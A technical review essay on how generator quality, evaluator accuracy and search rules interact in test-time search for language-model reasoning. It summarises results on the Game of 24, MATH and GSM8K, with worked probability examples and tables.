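Search with the 8B generator never beat a direct answer, whichever model was the evaluator. Switching to the 70B generator raised the success rate at least 18-fold, while switching from the 8B evaluator to the 70B one added less than a point. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore recommend pairing a large generator with a small evaluator, which saves money and barely lowers the success rate.

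The same pattern appeared on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which the player works out who always lies and who always tells the truth. With a 70B generator, search scored 52.0% with either an 8B or a 70B evaluator, compared with 40.4% for chain of thought.

Two further experiments each replaced one of the models with a simulation. When a program supplied ten candidate steps and controlled how many were viable, evaluators with 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters performed almost identically on the Game of 24. When a simulated evaluator chose the steps, the advantage of larger generators grew as its accuracy rose, since accurate evaluation helps more when there are more good steps to find. Even for the largest generator, under a quarter of the distinct candidates were viable at each of the first two steps.

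However, with the 70B generator, replacing the 2B evaluator with the 8B one tripled the success rate, which doesn't fit the claim that the evaluator brings only marginal gains. With the 2B evaluator, search was barely better than a single chain of thought. These results are consistent with judging these states requiring a certain level of competence, which the 8B model has and the 2B model lacks, with size adding little beyond that level.

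A model's size is only a rough guide to its quality as an evaluator. Feng and colleagues' trained evaluator did far better than a prompted one of the same size. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026) reports that every search method it tested scored substantially lower when an 8B model judged its own steps than when a specialised process reward model judged them. Comparing prompted models of three sizes therefore can't show how much a better evaluator of another kind would add.

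### Why both results can hold

A short calculation shows how the two components combine. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes an evaluator by two rates: t, the chance that it accepts a correct candidate, and f, the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If a share p of the generator's candidates are correct, the odds that an accepted candidate is correct are

p / (1 − p) × t / f

The first factor depends on the generator and the second on the evaluator. The table shows the resulting share of accepted candidates that are correct, assuming the evaluator is equally accurate on correct and wrong candidates.

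| | Generator right 5% of the time | Generator right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 80% accurate | 17% | 63% |
| Evaluator 90% accurate | 32% | 79% |

Neither the generator nor the evaluator matters more in general, but whichever varies more in an experiment will appear to matter more. Chen, White and colleagues fixed the generator and varied the evaluator up to a perfect one, so the evaluator seemed decisive. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared generators that differed enormously in their ability to solve this puzzle with evaluators that, apart from the smallest, were about equally good. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) similarly concludes that, for methods that sample complete answers, the generator's coverage of good answers and the evaluator's error rates jointly determine how far a method falls short of the best possible result.

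The same formula converts between the two papers' definitions of accuracy. In the simulations of Chen, Wang and colleagues, an 80% evaluator selects viable steps 80% of the time. If one candidate in five is viable (roughly the rate for their generators early on), an evaluator that judges 80% of individual candidates correctly would select viable steps only 50% of the time. To count as an 80% evaluator in the simulations, it would have to judge about 94% of candidates correctly.

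Search width also matters. A simulated evaluator that keeps five states, each viable with probability 0.2, retains at least one viable state 67% of the time, compared with 20% for an equally reliable evaluator that keeps only one.

Despite these conditions, the threshold has become a rule of thumb. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists tree search as requiring a reward model with at least 90% accuracy. Another survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), is more cautious. It considers search worthwhile when a task has a reliable check on final answers or a very good evaluator, and re-ranking often preferable when the evaluator's scores are only weakly related to correctness.

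### Real mistakes recur

Taking a majority vote over repeated judgements reduces the random errors that both papers simulate. If an evaluator is right 80% of the time and each judgement is independent, a vote over three judgements is right about 90% of the time, which roughly reaches the 90% threshold, and a vote over five is right about 94% of the time.

Real evaluators don't improve like this because, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out, repeated judgements of the same candidate are not independent. An evaluator biased against fractions would reject the one useful first step for 3, 3, 8, 8 every time. Its average accuracy could still be well above 90%, since few puzzles need fractions.

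Recurring mistakes can do less harm than random ones when the search runs only once. Suppose two evaluators are both 80% accurate, but one errs at random while the other is always right on 80% of puzzles and always wrong on the rest. A search that keeps a single state solves 51% of puzzles with the first evaluator and 80% with the second. If the search can restart twice and a final-answer checker recognises success, the first evaluator's rate rises to 88% and the second's stays at 80%. Simulations that assume random errors can therefore underestimate how well a single search works and overestimate how much repeated attempts help.

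A search can also favour candidates that its evaluator wrongly scores highly. When CodeLlama-13B both wrote and judged GSM8K programs, iterative correction cut its success rate to 10.2%, from 39.4% for a single program. Chen, White and colleagues found that when asked for a fix, the model often added explanations in ordinary English. The explanations shared words with the question, which raised the evaluator's score, but the program no longer ran. Rejecting programs that failed to run raised the success rate to 42.2%. A simulation that inverts scores at random would not produce this failure, because its errors don't depend on the candidates' content.

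Evaluators also make more mistakes at some steps than at others. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) measured how strongly a trained process reward model's scores correlated with whether the final answer was right. The correlation was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The early scores, which beam search relies on first, were the least predictive, as with LiteSearch's value model. With eight samples, re-ranking by the final score reached 72.7% on average across 23 sets of mathematics problems, while the best beam search reached 71.9% and generated considerably more text.

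How much harm an evaluator's errors do depends on whether the search can undo steps. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give the example of an evaluator whose scores arrive one step late. It gives every option for the current step the same score, but its scores at the next step show whether the choice was good. These scores therefore help only a search that can undo a step.

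In the Game of 24, a modestly accurate evaluator may not recognise 10, 13, 13 as a dead end until only two numbers remain. By then, a narrow beam may have already discarded 4, 4, 10, which can still make 24.

Rohatgi and colleagues also show that small errors in the same direction can add up. In another example, a method builds a long sequence of letters, and the evaluator overrates any sequence ending in "a" by 10%. As a result, "a" appears 52.4% of the time instead of 50%, which is hard to notice over ten letters but obvious over ten thousand. They want to reproduce the right distribution of answers, and every sequence in this example is equally acceptable. A search that needs only one correct answer could tolerate such a bias, as long as it didn't favour wrong answers.

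### Rejecting good steps and accepting bad ones

A single accuracy figure combines two kinds of mistake: *false rejections*, which discard good steps, and *false acceptances*, which keep bad ones. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) worked out how much each hurts performance when a model checks its own steps and tries again after a rejection.

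Let μ be the probability that a proposed step is good, e₋ the false rejection rate and e₊ the false acceptance rate. Each attempt has three possible results. The model accepts a good step with probability μ(1 − e₋), accepts a bad one with probability (1 − μ)e₊, and otherwise tries again. With unlimited attempts, the accepted step is good with probability

μ(1 − e₋) / (μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊)

and a solution with n steps succeeds with this probability raised to the power n. Without checking, each step is good with probability μ. Checking is therefore an improvement exactly when

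e₋ + e₊ < 1

Search helps as long as the model accepts good steps more often than bad ones. If 80% of proposed steps are good (μ = 0.8) and the model rejects 30% of good steps (e₋ = 0.3) and accepts 20% of bad ones (e₊ = 0.2), each accepted step is good 93% of the time, and a ten-step solution succeeds 50% of the time instead of 11%.

This requirement is far weaker than 90% accuracy, but the two come from different comparisons. Yu, Xia and colleagues compare checking with no checking, while Chen, White and colleagues compare tree search with re-ranking by the same evaluator. An evaluator can easily be accurate enough to be worth using but not accurate enough to justify tree search over re-ranking.

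The simple condition also assumes unlimited attempts. The expected number of attempts for a correct n-step solution is

n / (μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊)

so false rejections make a solution slower to reach, while false acceptances make it faster but less likely to be right. Consider a strict evaluator with e₋ = 0.5 and e₊ = 0.05, and a lenient one with these rates swapped. The generator proposes a good step half the time and the problem has three steps.

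| | Strict evaluator | Lenient evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Success with unlimited attempts | 75% | 28% |
| Expected attempts for a correct solution | 10.9 | 4.1 |
| Success within six attempts in total | 16% | 27% |

Both evaluators judge 72.5% of proposals correctly, and using either one raises the success rate above the 12.5% achieved without checking. The lenient evaluator works better when computation is limited, but the strict one works much better when there is plenty of it.

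Yu, Xia and colleagues tested the theory on very small models, with 1 to 16 million parameters, trained from scratch to multiply whole numbers and solve Sudoku puzzles. The results below are for the harder problems of the kind the models trained on, with the model giving each step a single verdict.

| Model and task | False acceptances | False rejections | Change in accuracy from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
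| 16 million, multiplication | 1.4% | 13.9% | +11.5 points |
| 4 million, multiplication | 2.4% | 23.6% | +5.3 points |
| 1 million, multiplication | 3.8% | 37.6% | −8.1 points |
| 4 million, Sudoku | 41.3% | 1.9% | +5.4 points |
| 16 million, Sudoku | 50.5% | 4.3% | +3.0 points |

The largest Sudoku model accepted half of its bad steps and still gained from checking. The smallest multiplication model rarely accepted a bad step but lost 8 points because it rejected more than a third of its good ones. Its two error rates total 41%, well within the theoretical limit.

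This probably happened because of what followed a rejection. In multiplication, a model's first attempt was its most likely step and later attempts were random samples, so a false rejection replaced a good step with a less reliable one. The model was also likely to repeat its errors. A rejected attempt suggests that the model handles that state badly, so its next proposal is less likely to be good and its next verdict is less likely to be right.

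Yu, Xia and colleagues derive a stricter condition for this situation. Let k be the lowest ratio between the chance of accepting a good step on one attempt and the chance on the attempt before. Checking is then sure to help if

e₋ / (k(1 − μ)) + e₊ < 1

where e₋ and μ are the rates on the first attempt and e₊ is the highest rate on any attempt. With μ = 0.8, k = 0.9 and e₊ = 0.1, false rejections have to stay below about 16%, whereas the simple condition allows anything up to 90%. A good generator tightens the limit, because most of what the evaluator can wrongly reject is good. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an evaluator that fails it may still help.

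Reinforcement learning on final answers mostly taught the models to approve more steps rather than judge them better. False rejections fell by more than 5 points in 25 of the cases that Yu, Xia and colleagues measured, and false acceptances rose in 20 of those 25. Leniency makes sense when attempts are limited, since each false rejection uses one up.

Whether wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a candidate does more harm also depends on where the search uses the evaluator. In a beam search, keeping the dead end 10, 13, 13 wastes one place in the beam, and the mistake usually becomes clear at the next step, but dropping the only solvable state leaves the search unable to solve the puzzle. When the evaluator chooses a final answer, accepting a wrong solution is worse because it ends the search, while rejecting a correct one does little harm if the batch contains another.

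Drawing more samples can't fix an evaluator's false acceptances. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied programs that a model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. If the tests let some wrong programs through, the share of wrong programs among those that pass stays the same however many the model writes. They also found that weaker models produced more of these false passes, so a weak model could not match a sufficiently strong one, even with many attempts. This limit applies even when the number of candidates doesn't affect the evaluator. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) found that accuracy on the Game of 24 can fall as a tree search grows.

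Acting on a correct verdict can itself do harm. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained an evaluator to predict when a language-model agent was about to fail. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent. On new tasks, the evaluator gave the failing attempt a higher risk score than the successful one in 94% of pairs. Yet on HotpotQA, the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64.0% without interventions to at most 38.5% with them.

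The reason is that an intervention can rescue a failing attempt but can also derail one that would have succeeded. If the agent fails at a rate F without help, and the interventions rescue a share r of the failures and disrupt a share d of the successes, the success rate changes by

F × r − (1 − F) × d

This is positive only when F exceeds d / (r + d). In a trial run with the agent Qwen-3-8B in a simulated household, r was 12% and d was 56%, so intervening would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and the best statistically significant gain in the full test was 2.8 points. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction of failures would add only 4 to 8 points, because the agents handled interruptions so badly.

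## What evaluator errors do as the search gets larger

An evaluator that is right 95% of the time can still make a large search fail. Suppose one candidate is solvable, such as 4, 4, 10, and the rest are dead ends. If the evaluator independently scores each dead end above the solvable state with probability 5%, then with m dead ends the solvable state ranks first with probability 0.95^m.

| Dead ends among the candidates | Solvable state ranked first | Solvable state in the top five |
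|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 100% |
| 15 | 46% | 99.9% |
| 63 | 4% | 79% |
| 255 | under 0.01% | 0.4% |

A wider beam only delays the harm from evaluator errors. In the Game of 24 that harm is limited, because there are at most 36 first steps and a search soon runs out of new dead ends. Written reasoning has no such limit on possible steps, so a larger search can keep finding new dead ends.

The example is pessimistic in one respect, because a larger pool normally contains more good states too. Suppose instead that 20% of candidates are good, and that the evaluator scores 4% that are bad above every good one and correctly scores the other 76% below the good ones. The top-scored of n candidates is good if the pool contains a good state and no overrated one, which has probability 0.96ⁿ − 0.76ⁿ.

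| Candidates | Pool contains a good state | Top-scored state is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 59% | 52% |
| 8 | 83% | 61% |
| 16 | 97% | 51% |
| 64 | over 99.9% | 7% |

Search improves results up to about eight candidates and then makes them worse, even though the evaluator stays the same. A fixed accuracy threshold, such as the 90% rule of thumb, can't account for this reversal.

### Random noise and blind spots

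Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive a limit on the useful size of a search. They model each score as the candidate's true quality plus random noise that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. One candidate is correct, and its quality exceeds that of the others by Δ. Among n − 1 wrong candidates, luck lifts the best score by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)). The single correct candidate gets no such lift on average. Setting the lift equal to Δ gives the largest pool at which they expect search to help:

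n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The limit is two candidates if the gap is as large as the noise, eight if the gap is twice as large, and 91 if it is three times as large. A modest improvement in the evaluator therefore allows a much larger search.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that only one candidate is correct. If one candidate in five is correct at every pool size, accuracy rises with pool size under the same noise, because very high scores come mostly from correct candidates. With Δ = σ, a candidate that scores one σ above the average wrong one is correct 29% of the time, and one that scores three σ above it is correct 75% of the time. Accuracy falls as such a pool grows only if the errors are worse than noise that affects all candidates equally. Blind spots, which are kinds of bad state that the evaluator reliably ranks at the top, would cause such a fall.

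Dalal and colleagues tested beam search with widths k from one to four on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, generating k continuations for each of the k surviving paths. The two evaluators were the generator's own perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is under that model, and a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels.

| Generator | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
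|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The contrast between the evaluators is clearer than the declines, which are at most about 1.5 standard errors. The experiment doesn't test the formula, because Dalal and colleagues didn't measure Δ or σ and because accuracy with the PRM was still highest at the largest width they tried.

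Narrow margins between the top candidates' scores are a practical warning sign. In 44% of the logged selections for Mistral on biology questions with perplexity scores, the top two candidates were within 0.1 of each other. In one case, a wrong path displaced the right one by 0.009. Anyone can check these margins without knowing the answers, but comparing search widths of one and two on a small labelled set would be a more direct test.

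### Where guided search falls behind plain sampling

Trained value models have the same problem. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, which draws independent solutions. The evaluators were an OVM, trained on final answers, and a PRM, trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels. The generators were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, fine-tuned for each task.

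*Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. With a single solution, PRM-guided search on GSM8K led repeated sampling in coverage by more than 20 points. It was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook OVM-guided search at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

The flaw was worse on harder and less familiar problems, where search should be most useful. The table gives the difference in points between the coverage of guided search and repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath.

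| MATH problems | OVM, 1 solution | OVM, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, after training only on levels 1 to 4 | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The PRM's larger deficits may partly reflect its training data, which was noisy and lacked some labels.

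The comparison favors search in that search generated eight continuations for every path it kept, so it produced several times as much text as repeated sampling for the same number of finished solutions. But it also puts search at a disadvantage, because coverage rewards variety and the paths that beam search keeps often share their early steps and so fail together. Also, a user's accuracy equals coverage only when an exact checker can pick out the correct solution.

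#### How selections fail

To find the cause, Yu, Li and Wang examined searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They called a candidate *valid* if at least one of its rollouts (4 on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) reached the right answer. A selection failed if valid candidates were available and the evaluator kept none of them. If the generator had produced no valid candidate at some step, they attributed the failure to the generator instead.

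Failed selections accounted for 84% to 89% of the unsolved GSM8K problems and 77% to 80% of the unsolved MATH problems. These shares probably overstate the evaluator's mistakes somewhat. A state from which the generator succeeds only 5% of the time should get a low score from a value model, but it has a 56% chance of counting as valid after 16 rollouts.

A second test covered only the first selection and increased the number of candidates to 256. As the number grew, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but the evaluator's success at keeping one barely improved, levelled off or even fell. Failures were most common where valid candidates made up the smallest share of the pool. We would expect this from the opening example, because each valid candidate then competes with many invalid ones that the evaluator might overrate.

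#### What helped

The simplest remedy was to draw candidates partly at random, with probability proportional to exp(score / T), instead of keeping the top eight. The temperature T controls the randomness. At T = 10, a candidate with a score of 1 is only about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of 0. Yet this nearly random choice kept a valid candidate more often than the value model's top eight did, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on difficulty levels absent from training.

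If a fifth of 64 candidates are valid, eight random picks include at least one valid candidate about 85% of the time. The eight top-ranked candidates can do worse if they are similar and share the same fault. However, the test replayed recorded selections rather than running whole searches, and it did not count how many valid candidates survived.

The other remedy was to finish each candidate once and have the same evaluator score the completed solution. Used alone, this score improved selection by 1.8 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH. The method works because the evaluator judges finished solutions more accurately than unfinished ones, but it requires an extra rollout for every candidate.

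*Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (2025), a later paper by the same researchers, changes both the value model and the selection rule. It adds ten output components to the value model, each with its own fixed random offset. Training adjusts the components to cancel these offsets, but this works well only for text like the training data, so the components disagree about unfamiliar states. To select states, the program draws a random mixture of the components, keeps the candidate that scores highest under that mixture, and repeats until it has enough different candidates.

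| Coverage on GSM8K with Mistral 7B | 1 solution | 8 solutions | 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 52.9% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Search with ordinary value model | 75.4% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| Search with uncertainty | 67.8% | 87.5% | 90.5% |

With 16 solutions, the new search avoids most of the loss but only matches repeated sampling, which generates much less text. With one solution, it does worse than search with the ordinary value model, because taking risks does more harm when the search can keep only one path. Adding a bonus for uncertainty did worse than ignoring uncertainty, perhaps because the bonus favours the states that the model is most likely to overrate.

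### The best answer available and the answer chosen

Without an exact checker, an evaluator has to choose the final answer, and it may pass over a correct one. The resulting loss in accuracy is the gap between coverage and the accuracy of the chosen answers. Coverage keeps rising as the generator produces more samples, but the accuracy of the chosen answers may not, so the gap can widen. In the second table of the opening example, it grows from 7 points with 4 candidates to 46 points with 16.

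The gap between a model's most likely answer and the best of many samples is large in practice. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics and tested it on 500 MATH problems. The model's most likely answer was right on about 40% of them, but at least one of 64 samples was right on close to 85%.

They trained PRMs on 500, 3,000 and 7,086 questions to see whether more training data would help an evaluator find those answers. They estimated the value of each step from 16 rollouts, and the largest set contained 97,000 solutions. Training on more questions brought the predictions closer to reference values from 128 rollouts. It also improved re-ranking and beam search, and the beam search used fewer tokens.

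Even so, "a remarkable gap" remained between the best of these PRMs and an oracle. Xiang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which search accuracy rose with the logarithm of the amount of training data. Under that trend, each doubling of the data adds about the same number of points, so each equal gain takes more data than the last. Their own experiment covers a fourteenfold range of data and one model size, which is too little to show where the improvement would stop.

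### ReSCALE: spreading the search more evenly

Changing the search method can also improve results. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* introduces ReSCALE, which changes how Monte Carlo tree search chooses among next steps without changing the generator or value network.

The standard method, borrowed from the game-playing program AlphaZero, directs each simulation towards steps with high average values, with a bonus for steps that the generator gives a high probability and the search has seldom visited. At the end, it favours the most visited step. An early overestimate of a step's value can therefore attract visits that later count in the step's favour. In the paper's failed searches, a few steps received most of the visits, and the imbalance grew with the budget.

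ReSCALE uses a tournament called *Sequential Halving* for the choice at the root of the tree. With eight candidate steps and 24 simulations, it works as follows:

1. Each of the eight steps gets one simulation, and the worse half drop out.
2. Each of the remaining four gets two simulations, and half drop out again.
3. Each of the last two gets four, and the better one wins.

ReSCALE ranks each step by adding the logarithm of the generator's probability for the step, a random number and a multiple of the step's value. The random number is drawn from a Gumbel distribution, which makes the initial choice of candidates equivalent to sampling different steps from the generator. The multiplier on the value is at least 50, so a difference of 0.1 in value outweighs a tenfold difference in probability. ReSCALE still relies heavily on the value model, but it gives every surviving step the same number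 of simulations before the next cut.

In the paper's tests, both methods used a fine-tuned Llama2-7B generator and a value network of the same size. The figures are averages over several settings at each budget.

| Budget | GSM8K, standard | GSM8K, ReSCALE | Game of 24, standard | Game of 24, ReSCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% |
| Medium | 56.7% | 57.9% | 84.3% | 83.4% |
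| Large | 53.6% | 58.4% | 82.9% | 85.3% |

On average, ReSCALE kept improving as the budget grew, while the standard search got worse at the largest budget. In a separate test on GSM8K, removing Sequential Halving lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the random numbers lowered it by 1.7.

The GSM8K result is convincing, but the Game of 24 result is weaker. The standard search declines by only 1.4 points there, and results varied by about a point between settings. The standard search's best setting at the small budget solved 86.7% of the puzzles, more than any setting of ReSCALE at any budget. Someone who can tune a small search on labelled puzzles may therefore not need a large one. ReSCALE's advantage is that adding computation without such tuning is less likely to lower accuracy.

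### Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, avoid choosing the highest score altogether. Their method, VGSC, samples steps from the generator and uses two evaluators to decide whether to accept each one. The first is a PRM that estimates the probability V that the step is correct. The second is a value model, trained on rollouts, that estimates the probability Q of eventually reaching the right answer. The aim is to choose each next step y with probability proportional to

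P(y) × V(y)^α × Q(y)^α

where P is the generator's probability for the step and α sets how much weight the evaluators get. With α = 0, the method just samples from the generator. Larger values move it closer to always taking the best-scored step.

The program draws a step from the generator and accepts it with probability (V × Q)^α, so it doesn't need to calculate P. If it rejects the step, it draws another, up to five in total. If it rejects all five, it picks one of them at random, favouring those with higher scores. After completing five solutions, it returns the most common answer.

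In the Game of 24, 4 + 9 and 13 − 9 are both correct arithmetic, so V is about 1 for each. If Q is 0.01 for the first and 0.3 for the second, the program with α = 1 is thirty times as likely to accept 13 − 9. It can still accept an overrated dead end, but that step doesn't automatically displace every good one, as it might in a beam search. The other four solutions may avoid it.

The paper's probability argument fits α = 1 better than the settings that worked best. In the exact formula, the last factor is the average of V^α over possible continuations, whereas the program uses Q^α. Suppose half the continuations from one state are certainly right and half certainly wrong, while from another state only a quarter are right. The exact formula favours the first state by 2 to 1 for any positive α, but with α = 10 the program favours it by 1,024 to 1. The limit of five draws also matters, because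 the program rejected all five at about 46% of steps with α = 1, and more often with larger values.

The main experiment paired a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen generator with two 7-billion-parameter evaluators. Both evaluators had trained on problems from the MATH training set, but not on the other four test sets: olympiad mathematics, multiple-choice questions on science and on common sense, and the Knights and Knaves logic puzzles.

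| Method | MATH | Olympiad | Science | Common sense | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 70.6% | 33.6% | 56.0% | 35.1% | 44.2% |
| Vote over 25 solutions, weighted by V | 80.5% | 43.6% | 67.0% | 49.8% | 56.2% |
| Beam search on V | 77.4% | 38.5% | 44.8% | 31.1% | 38.0% |
| Beam search on Q, then a vote | 79.0% | 43.8% | 66.6% | 49.5% | 64.5% |
| VGSC, α = 10 | 81.1% | 45.0% | 70.3% | 54.5% | 64.5% |

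On MATH, VGSC was barely better than the weighted vote, which generated nearly as many tokens. VGSC's advantage came mostly from the unfamiliar subjects. In three of those subjects, beam search on V did worse than generating a single solution. In a smaller test with 100 problems per set, beam search on V also began to lose accuracy as its budget grew, on both olympiad problems and science questions.

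Most of VGSC's computation goes to running two large evaluators. Fadeeva and colleagues estimate that VGSC takes over six times as much computation as a plain vote over 25 solutions, which scored 56.2% on average against VGSC's 63.1%. A plain vote over about 160 solutions would have been a fairer comparison. But going from 5 solutions to 25 added only 3.2 points to the plain vote's score, so more solutions alone would probably not have closed the gap.

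### Verify to Amplify: what a learned verifier can guarantee

All these remedies start with a finished evaluator. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) instead studies how to train a step verifier so that its errors stay rare during the search. It counts false acceptances (*soundness mistakes*) separately from false rejections (*completeness mistakes*).

The system asks one or more generators for a next step until the verifier accepts one, then moves on. If too many attempts fail, it answers "I don't know". The generators can be weak, but for a share γ of the problems, whenever they reach a correct partial solution, at least one of them must produce a correct next step with probability at least a.

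If the generator gets each step right with probability a = 0.2, it might solve a ten-step problem only once in ten million attempts on its own. With a perfect verifier and 35 tries per step, it would reach a correct solution more than 99% of the time.

The main theorem extends this to a verifier that has to learn from its mistakes. Suppose a learning algorithm makes at most M_s soundness mistakes and M_c completeness mistakes on any sequence of examples. For a chosen error level ε, define

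ε_s = ε × M_s / (M_s + M_c) and ε_c = ε × M_c / (M_s + M_c)

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training, the resulting system

- gives a wrong solution to at most a share ε_s of new problems, and
- answers "I don't know" to at most a share (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ.

Up to a constant factor, the number of training problems required is

(M_s + M_c) / ε + (1/ε) × (M_s + M_c) / (min(M_s, M_c) + 1) × log((M_s + M_c) / δ)

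If M_s = 1, M_c = 99 and ε = 0.1, the system gives wrong solutions to at most 0.1% of problems, and completeness mistakes add at most 9.9% to the "I don't know" answers.

Ruling out soundness mistakes entirely can greatly increase the total number of mistakes. If the correct verifier is one of 1,024 possibilities, a learner that never accepts a wrong step may make up to 1,023 completeness mistakes before finding it. Allowing one soundness mistake reduces the worst-case total to at most 44, and treating both kinds of mistake alike reduces it to 10.

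How the verifier is trained matters as much as the bounds. It learns from steps that the generators propose in response to its own verdicts, so when a mistake leads the search to an unusual state, the resulting steps become training examples. Balcan and colleagues prove that imitating a perfect verifier can't always replace this kind of training. In their example, a wrong rejection makes the generator propose a bad step that it never proposed under the perfect verifier. A verifier trained only on the perfect verifier's interactions has never seen that step, so it may not recognise it as bad. This result supports training value models on states that the search reaches.

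The assumptions are strong. The set of verifiers that the algorithm can learn must include a perfect one, new problems must come from the same source as the training problems, and an expert must label the steps. With 35 tries at each of ten steps, one training problem could need 350 labels. "Correct" must also mean that the step leaves the problem solvable, or the system could accept 4 + 9 and be unable to reach a solution.

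In the Game of 24, the exact solver can supply such labels. For a neural PRM in mathematics, the theorem gives a numerical guarantee only if someone can bound how many mistakes the network will make while learning.

### The value model or the search rule?

Evaluator errors are the root cause. If no dead end ever outscored a solvable state, extra candidates could not push a solvable one out of the beam. But the search rule determines how much damage a given error does. Fadeeva and colleagues' experiments show how evaluator errors and the search rule interact. The table gives average accuracy over their five test sets.

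| Search rule | V only | Q only | V × Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, top-scored answer | 46.0% | 58.7% | 53.6% |
| Beam search, majority vote | 57.0% | 60.7% | 60.8% |
| VGSC, α = 10 | 61.8% | 62.4% | 63.1% |

Under beam search, the choice of score (Q, V, or both together) changes accuracy by up to 12.7 points, and adding V to Q makes the result worse. Voting among the beam's finished solutions recovers 11 of the points lost by using V alone. With VGSC at α = 10, all three scores give nearly the same accuracy. The choice matters more at α = 5, where VGSC scored 57.5% with Q alone and 61.9% with both.

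A better search rule can't make up for information missing from the evaluator's scores. Yu, Li and Wang report that their uncertainty-aware search helped on GSM8K but was ineffective on MATH, where the value model was too poor. Changing the rule is the easier fix when an evaluator has some skill on a task but results get worse as the search grows, as ReSCALE shows. If the evaluator can barely tell good states from bad ones, it has to improve before a larger search is worth running.

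## Whether the puzzle results hold for mathematics, agents and reasoning models

Most experiments on the Game of 24 paired an evaluator with a generator that usually failed on its own. Newer generators rarely fail, and many write one long chain of reasoning in which they try an idea, drop it and try another without a search program. Results from steering GPT-4 or a small Llama model through three separate steps may not apply to them.

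### What the Game of 24 still measures

In May 2023, GPT-4 solved 4% of a set of hard puzzles with a single chain of thought. Two years later, *MIRAGE* (Lagzian, Anumasa and Liu, 2025) reported 90.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash with the same kind of prompt and 99.2% with its own method. In that method, a small model ranks 20 ways of looking at a problem, such as algebraic or probabilistic, and the solver works through them until an answer's confidence score passes a threshold. Gemini needed an average of 1.13 attempts per puzzle and no search tree. All the paper's percentages for the puzzle are multiples of 0.4, which suggests that the test set had 250 puzzles and the method failed on two. The puzzles came from the full list of 1,362, so they may be easier than those GPT-4 faced.

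Some 2025 results were much lower. In *A Fragile Number Sense*, Rahman and Mishra (2025) gave reasoning models 25 puzzles in one prompt and forbade them to write code. In June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 76%, o3 54% and DeepSeek R1 47%. Rahman and Mishra conclude that such models are weak at trial-and-error search. However, a model that has to finish 25 searches in one reply may cut some short, so the test also measures persistence.

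Search methods can't be ranked on puzzles that models nearly always solve. If a generator solves 95 of 100 puzzles without help, a perfect evaluator can add at most five, too few for a significant difference at the 5% level in a sign test. *Recursive Agentic Reasoning* (2026) discarded a first round of tests on mathematics sets for this reason. In the *interwhen* experiments, Tree of Thoughts solved no more puzzles than a single run of the same reasoning model.

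The puzzle is also unusually easy to search. Hamm and Ajanovic measured its *width*, a concept from classical planning. A search of width w discards every state that contains no new combination of w facts, and a problem's width is the smallest w at which such a search still finds a solution. The puzzles had an average width of 1.74, and none exceeded 3. This pruning rule could discard 88.2% of states, leaving about 440 of the 3,698 in an average puzzle. A pruning method that works well here may therefore do worse on problems with greater width.

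The puzzle is still just as useful for testing evaluators directly, because the exact solver can label all of the roughly 5 million states in the 1,362 puzzles, counting repeats. An experimenter can check an evaluator's judgment of the state 10, 13, 13 even if no current generator would get stuck there. Ordinary reasoning has no such labels. As *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes* (2026) points out, nobody can observe the value of a possible next token directly, so researchers have to estimate it from rollouts.

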